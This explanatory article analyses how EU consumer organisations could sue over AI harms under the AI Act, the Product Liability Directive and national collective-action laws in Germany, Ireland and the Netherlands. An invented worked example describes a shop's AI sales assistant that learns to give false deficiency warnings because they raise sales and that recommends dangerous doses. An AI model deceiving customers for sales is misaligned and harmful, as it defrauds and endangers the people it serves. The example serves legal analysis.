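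The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive did not affect the presumptions in Article 10 of the revised Product Liability Directive. A court must presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered, if the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use, or if it did not meet mandatory safety requirements intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. If the product was defective and the harm is typical of such a defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

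The presumption about safety requirements makes the AI Act useful in compensation claims. For example, once the high-risk rules apply, proof that a medical AI system broke the Act's accuracy requirements could help an injured patient show that the system was defective. The patient would not need to show that the Act itself supports a tort claim.

Annex I to the Representative Actions Directive still lists the 1985 Product Liability Directive as its first entry. Under the new Product Liability Directive, references to the old one count as references to the new one, so qualified entities can bring collective claims under the new rules without an amendment to the annex.

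### A worked example

The facts and numbers in this example are invented. An online health shop develops an AI sales assistant and puts it into service on 15 December 2026. The assistant learns to give false warnings about vitamin deficiency because they increase sales. After receiving these warnings, 100,000 consumers each pay €80 extra for a larger package than they had asked for. A qualified entity claims €8 million.

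The ban on manipulative AI applies only if the harm is significant, and the shop argues that €80 is not. The entity replies that the ban also covers harm to groups, and that the group lost €8 million. A court could decide either way, so the entity should also rely on the rules against unfair commercial practices, which prohibit misleading sales claims without requiring significant harm.

The shop then denies fault because nobody told the assistant to give false warnings. This defence wouldn't prevent an injunction, but it could defeat a tort claim if the shop had taken reasonable care. The entity could use Article 18 to request complaint records and test results. If these show that managers knew about the false warnings in January and kept the assistant running until June, negligence would be fairly easy to prove for those months.

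Causation is harder to prove because the entity must connect the shop's failure to the false warnings, and the warnings to the purchases. Suppose the shop's own sales tests suggest that 30,000 of the buyers would have chosen the larger package anyway. That leaves 70,000 people with a loss of €80 each, or €5.6 million in total, but nobody can tell which buyers they are. National law determines whether the court can award all 100,000 buyers an average of €56 or must require individual proof.

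The withdrawn proposal would have changed little here. Its disclosure rule would not have applied, because an ordinary sales assistant is not a high-risk system. If the court had found causation excessively difficult to prove, it could have presumed that the shop's negligence led to the false warnings. The entity would still have had to prove that the warnings led to the purchases, which is the main dispute. The shop could also have argued that the assistant only gave advice and that the customers made the decisions. The proposal did not cover contractual claims.

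Suppose the assistant also recommended dangerous doses, and 200 customers needed hospital treatment. They lost an average of €5,000 each, so their claims total €1 million. The new Product Liability Directive covers personal injury, and the shop counts as the manufacturer because it developed the assistant for its own use. The customers do not have to prove negligence, and they can use the directive's presumptions about defects and causation. The shop's best defence may be that bad advice is information, which the directive's preamble does not treat as a product. The customers would reply that the defective product is the software that generated the advice. The €80 overcharges remain outside the directive because they are purely financial losses.

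Something similar applies to psychological harm. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggested that the two liability proposals might help some victims of manipulative therapy chatbots sue the manufacturers. The new Product Liability Directive can still help a victim who has a medically recognised illness, but not one whom the chatbot only persuaded to spend too much.

The withdrawn proposal would have mattered more to the injured customers if the shop had bought the assistant from a software firm and ignored an instruction not to use it for dosage advice. The shop would then generally not be the assistant's manufacturer, and the firm could argue that its product was safe when used as instructed. The customers would probably have to sue the shop under national tort law and prove, among other things, that ignoring the instruction led to the dangerous advice. The proposal would have let a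 court presume that link if it was excessively difficult to prove.

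## How national law and money decide whether actions are brought

Even a qualified entity with good evidence and a sound legal basis needs a national statute that lets it sue and enough money to fund the case until judgment. Both vary widely between member states.

The AI Act's duties bind companies directly, but Article 110 amends a directive, which binds member states. The directive requires each state to give qualified entities a right to sue, and that right comes from the national statute that implements it. If national law has not been updated to match Annex I, courts must interpret it in line with the directive, but only as far as its wording allows.

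How much this matters depends on how each country drafted its law. Statutes that cover all consumer claims, or that refer to the Annex as amended, needed no change when the AI Act was added to it. A statute with its own copy of the Annex's list may need a new entry, and Article 110 sets no separate deadline for adding one.

Spain is the only member state that has not finished transposing the Directive, according to BEUC's *From Collective Harm to Redress* (2026), a September newsletter from the European umbrella group for consumer organisations. Transposition was due in December 2022. By September 2026, the Spanish parliament had postponed its deadline for amendments to the draft law 53 times, apparently because the parties disagree about opt-out actions and outside funding. The Commission sent Spain a formal warning in April 2026 and could ask the Court of Justice for financial sanctions.

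### Germany

Section 2 of the German Injunctions Act lets consumer organisations seek orders against companies that break consumer protection laws, and section 2(2) lists such laws. The consumer federation vzbv, which brought the Facebook cases, wants the AI Act added to that list. It asked for this in its comments on an early draft of Germany's AI implementing law (vzbv, 2025). Blinn (2026), in *Verbraucher:innen bei KI-Aufsicht berücksichtigen!*, repeated the request on vzbv's behalf for a parliamentary hearing in March 2026 and supplied the wording for a new number 58. Blinn argued that Germany had copied the rest of Annex I into its own law and had no reason to treat this addition differently.

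Parliament did not add the AI Act to the list in the Injunctions Act. The amendments it adopted on 11 June, set out in the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), met another of vzbv's requests, for a user-friendly complaints system. The final law, which the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), the official gazette, published on 28 July, amends three other statutes. Legislators did add the AI Act to a list in one of these, which protects whistleblowers. They may have overlooked the Injunctions Act or thought the addition unnecessary.

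There is a decent case that listing was unnecessary, because the German list isn't exhaustive. In the government's 2023 bill, it opens with "insbesondere", meaning "in particular". Courts had already treated an earlier version as non-exhaustive. In one case, vzbv sued an online shop that refused to collect payment from a German resident's bank account in Luxembourg, although an EU payments regulation forbids such refusals. The regulation was not on the list, but vzbv won. In *SEPA-Lastschrift* (2020), the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, held that an unlisted rule qualifies if consumer protection is one of its real purposes and not just a side effect, and if it gives businesses duties towards consumers. The 2023 bill then added the payments regulation to the list.

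The AI Act's ban on manipulative AI and its duty to tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot should pass this test. The duty to prepare technical documentation for authorities would probably fail. The Bundesgerichtshof also upheld vzbv's claim under unfair competition law, which gives consumer organisations a second route when a company breaks a rule on market conduct.

Relying on an unlisted law is still risky. In OLG Dresden (2025), a regional appeal court held that section 138 of the Civil Code, which makes immoral transactions void, is not a consumer protection law, so the claimant could not use section 2. The case for treating the AI Act as a consumer protection law is stronger, because EU law requires Germany to allow injunction actions over it. A consumer organisation should usually win this argument, but it may have to pay lawyers through several courts because the statute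 does not list the Act.

Claims for money fall under the separate Consumer Rights Enforcement Act of 2023, which does not limit them to breaches of listed laws. *Das bundesrechtliche Verbandsklagerecht* (2025), an overview by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste), describes the Act's redress action as a request for a court order requiring a company to provide something, such as a payment, to the affected consumers. A model declaratory action only settles common questions of fact or law. The text that the Bundestag (2023) passed also treats businesses with fewer than ten staff and at most €2 million in annual turnover or assets as consumers. A freelance designer whose AI software fails could therefore join a German redress action, even though the Directive does not cover such businesses.

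The missing entry thus affects injunctions but not claims for money.

### Ireland

Many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, and under EU jurisdiction rules a claimant can generally sue a company where it is based. Irish law therefore matters to consumers outside Ireland too.

*The Representative Actions Directive and the rise of artificial intelligence*, a briefing by the law firm Matheson, says that the Irish statute of 2023 has been fully in force since 30 April 2024. The statute uses a schedule to identify the laws it covers, so adding a law to the EU's Annex does not by itself change the Irish text. If the schedule does not include the AI Act, a claimant must persuade the High Court to interpret the statute as covering it. That would be harder than in Germany if the court treats the schedule as a closed list.

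Money is probably the bigger obstacle. Few non-profit claimants can afford to sue Google or Meta on their own, and Irish law prohibits anyone without a legitimate interest in a lawsuit from funding it. The prohibition comes from rules against "maintenance" (paying for someone else's case) and "champerty" (doing so for a share of the winnings). *A law from 1634 is why Europeans cannot sue Big Tech together* (Stanciuc, 2026) traces the ban to a 1634 statute and reports that no other EU country has one. England abolished both offences in 1967.

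Ireland has three qualified entities: the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, NOYB and Digital Rights Ireland. All three work on privacy or digital rights, so they would be natural claimants in an AI case. But by late August 2026, campaigners had filed only one collective action there, according to Stanciuc, who draws on reporting by Politico. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties brought it against Microsoft over online advertising, relying on the GDPR, and the High Court allowed it to proceed in May 2025.

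The headline about Europeans goes too far, however, because Dutch organisations sue large technology companies regularly.

### The Netherlands

Since 2020, Dutch law has let foundations and associations bring collective actions for damages over almost any kind of civil claim. It does not limit these actions to a list of laws, so an organisation could rely on the AI Act there without waiting for Article 110. People who live in the Netherlands are part of the case unless they opt out.

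In Dutch collective actions, people abroad normally have to opt in, but courts can make exceptions. BEUC reports that in July 2026 an Amsterdam court allowed about 161 Belgian victims of an alleged gold investment fraud to be included in a case against the banks ING and bunq unless they opted out. An organisation suing over the AI Act shouldn't count on similar treatment, because the Directive's rule that consumers abroad must opt in now applies to AI Act cases.

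Before considering a claim, Dutch courts closely examine the organisation bringing it. An official evaluation found that this admissibility stage took 554 days on average at first instance. One organisation, The Privacy Collective, sued the software companies Oracle and Salesforce for up to €5 billion over the tracking of around ten million internet users. It cited "likes" on a website as evidence of support. An appeal court accepted the likes, together with backing from civil society groups, as enough support, but in July 2026 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the appeal court had set the threshold too low. The organisation must show that a sufficiently large part of the group it represents supports the case, and anonymous likes count only if the organisation can connect them to individuals.

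Proving harm is also difficult. BEUC summarises a study of 16 Dutch collective actions under the GDPR, with claims totalling more than €80 billion. The study found that damage was hard to establish for a whole group, especially where people had lost control over their data or feared its future misuse. The same problem would arise in a claim over a chatbot that users weren't told was AI.

### Who pays, and who joins

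In the invented example used earlier, a health shop's AI sales assistant overcharged 100,000 customers by €80 each. If they all live in the Netherlands and nobody opts out, the claim is worth €8 million. If they all live in Germany, they have to register, and people rarely bother for €80. If 3% do, the claim falls to €240,000, and the shop would keep most of the money even if it lost. The €240,000 might not even cover the lawyers and technical experts needed to prove what the assistant did.

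Outside funders do the same calculation. German law bars a redress action if the funder has been promised more than 10% of what the company must pay, which here would be €24,000. German claimant organisations may get no more than 5% of their funding from companies. These limits protect consumers from organisations that serve an investor or a competitor, but they also rule out most ways of paying for a small case.

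Injunctions produce no money for a funder to share. In the Luxembourg bank account case, vzbv won its order and €214 for the cost of its warning letter. Consumer organisations will therefore have to pay for most AI Act injunctions from membership fees, donations or public grants. The Directive requires member states to ensure that costs do not prevent qualified entities from suing. It mentions public funding and lower court fees as possible ways to do so, but lets member states decide the amount.

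The Directive also requires the losing side to pay the winner's costs, as national law provides. This discourages both weak claims and uncertain ones, and every early case under the AI Act will be uncertain. A large AI company can afford to lose much more easily than a consumer organisation can. Individual consumers normally pay none of the other side's costs, although member states may let the entity bringing the action charge them a modest fee for joining.

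Business groups worry that funders will treat consumer claims as investments and that companies will settle weak cases to avoid expense and bad publicity. They also fear facing several lawsuits over the same conduct. The Directive addresses some of these concerns by barring funders from steering a case against consumers' interests or financing a claim against their own competitors, and by requiring that courts be able to dismiss manifestly unfounded cases early. A consumer also cannot be represented in two actions against the same trader over the same matter, but entities in different countries can still sue over the same AI system on behalf of different groups.

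A single lawsuit covering everyone affected would often suit both sides better, but it is hard to arrange. Qualified entities can sue across borders, but EU jurisdiction rules contain no specific provisions for collective actions. As BEUC notes, the Commission has acknowledged that claimants would usually have to go to more than one court. The Commission consulted on changing the jurisdiction rules until 24 November 2026.

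Consumer groups complain mostly about delay and cost. In Slovenia, BEUC's member ZPS waited almost four years for a court to decide whether its case against a bank could go ahead, and the court then dismissed it without considering the merits. The Dutch claims for billions give businesses some reason for concern, but the Supreme Court's ruling suggests that judges can address it. Elsewhere the evidence suggests that businesses have little reason for concern. Matheson, whose clients are more likely to be defendants, says that claimants have brought only a limited number of cases under the Directive across the EU.

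Weak public enforcement would make private lawsuits more important. The German government's bill provided for 43 posts at the Federal Network Agency, the main AI regulator, down from 129 in an earlier draft. Blinn points out that the same agency got 99 posts for its work on the Digital Services Act.

### Cases so far

None of the actions in BEUC's September newsletter appears to rely on the AI Act. The newsletter covers only a selection of actions, so such cases may exist elsewhere. It would not be surprising if there were few, because Article 110 had applied for little more than a month and the high-risk rules did not yet apply.

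Consumer organisations have already sued over AI on other grounds. In 2025, the consumer advice centre of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia sought a provisional order to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It relied on the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused the order on 23 May 2025. It took the preliminary view that Meta had a legitimate interest in using the posts and that users could object. Article 110 would not have helped much, because the dispute was about whether Meta could use personal data, which the AI Act largely leaves to the GDPR.

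The largest sums have come from the United States, where a class action doesn't need an approved non-profit as claimant. Matheson describes two settlements. The facial recognition company Clearview AI collected people's photographs from the web, and those people sued over biometric privacy and obtained a settlement worth $51.75 million in March 2025. Authors sued Anthropic for using their books to train its chatbot Claude, and the company agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work. The Directive would not cover the authors' case, because they were protecting their professional work rather than acting as consumers.

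An Austrian case against Ryanair is a more realistic model for Article 110, though it did not involve AI. The consumer association VKI sought an injunction against 15 clauses on extra fees, including €55 for checking in at the airport. In June 2026 it announced that the Austrian Supreme Court had found 14 of them unlawful. VKI then published a template letter for passengers to request refunds. An organisation that won an injunction against a manipulative sales bot could do the same, at far less cost than a redress action, provided that contract law or another law entitled customers to a refund.

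### What could change

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act in November 2026 in response to concerns about manipulative and addictive design in online services. In June 2026, the Dutch foundation SOMI had announced a collective action against Snapchat over such design, demanding up to €1,000 per affected consumer. Clearer rules could make similar claims easier to prove, including claims about AI products, without the AI Act's requirement of significant harm. But nobody can sue under the Act while it is still a proposal, and even after adoption, qualified entities could use the new rules under the Directive only if Annex I covers them.

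Better information about how the Directive works will also take time. Member states must send the Commission their first figures on the number of concluded representative actions, the types of infringement and the outcomes by 26 June 2027. Few cases over the AI Act will have finished by then. If an organisation filed a Dutch action today and the admissibility stage, in which the court decides whether to hear the case, took the average 554 days, that stage would end about two weeks before 26 June 2028, the earliest date for the Commission's evaluation of the Directive.
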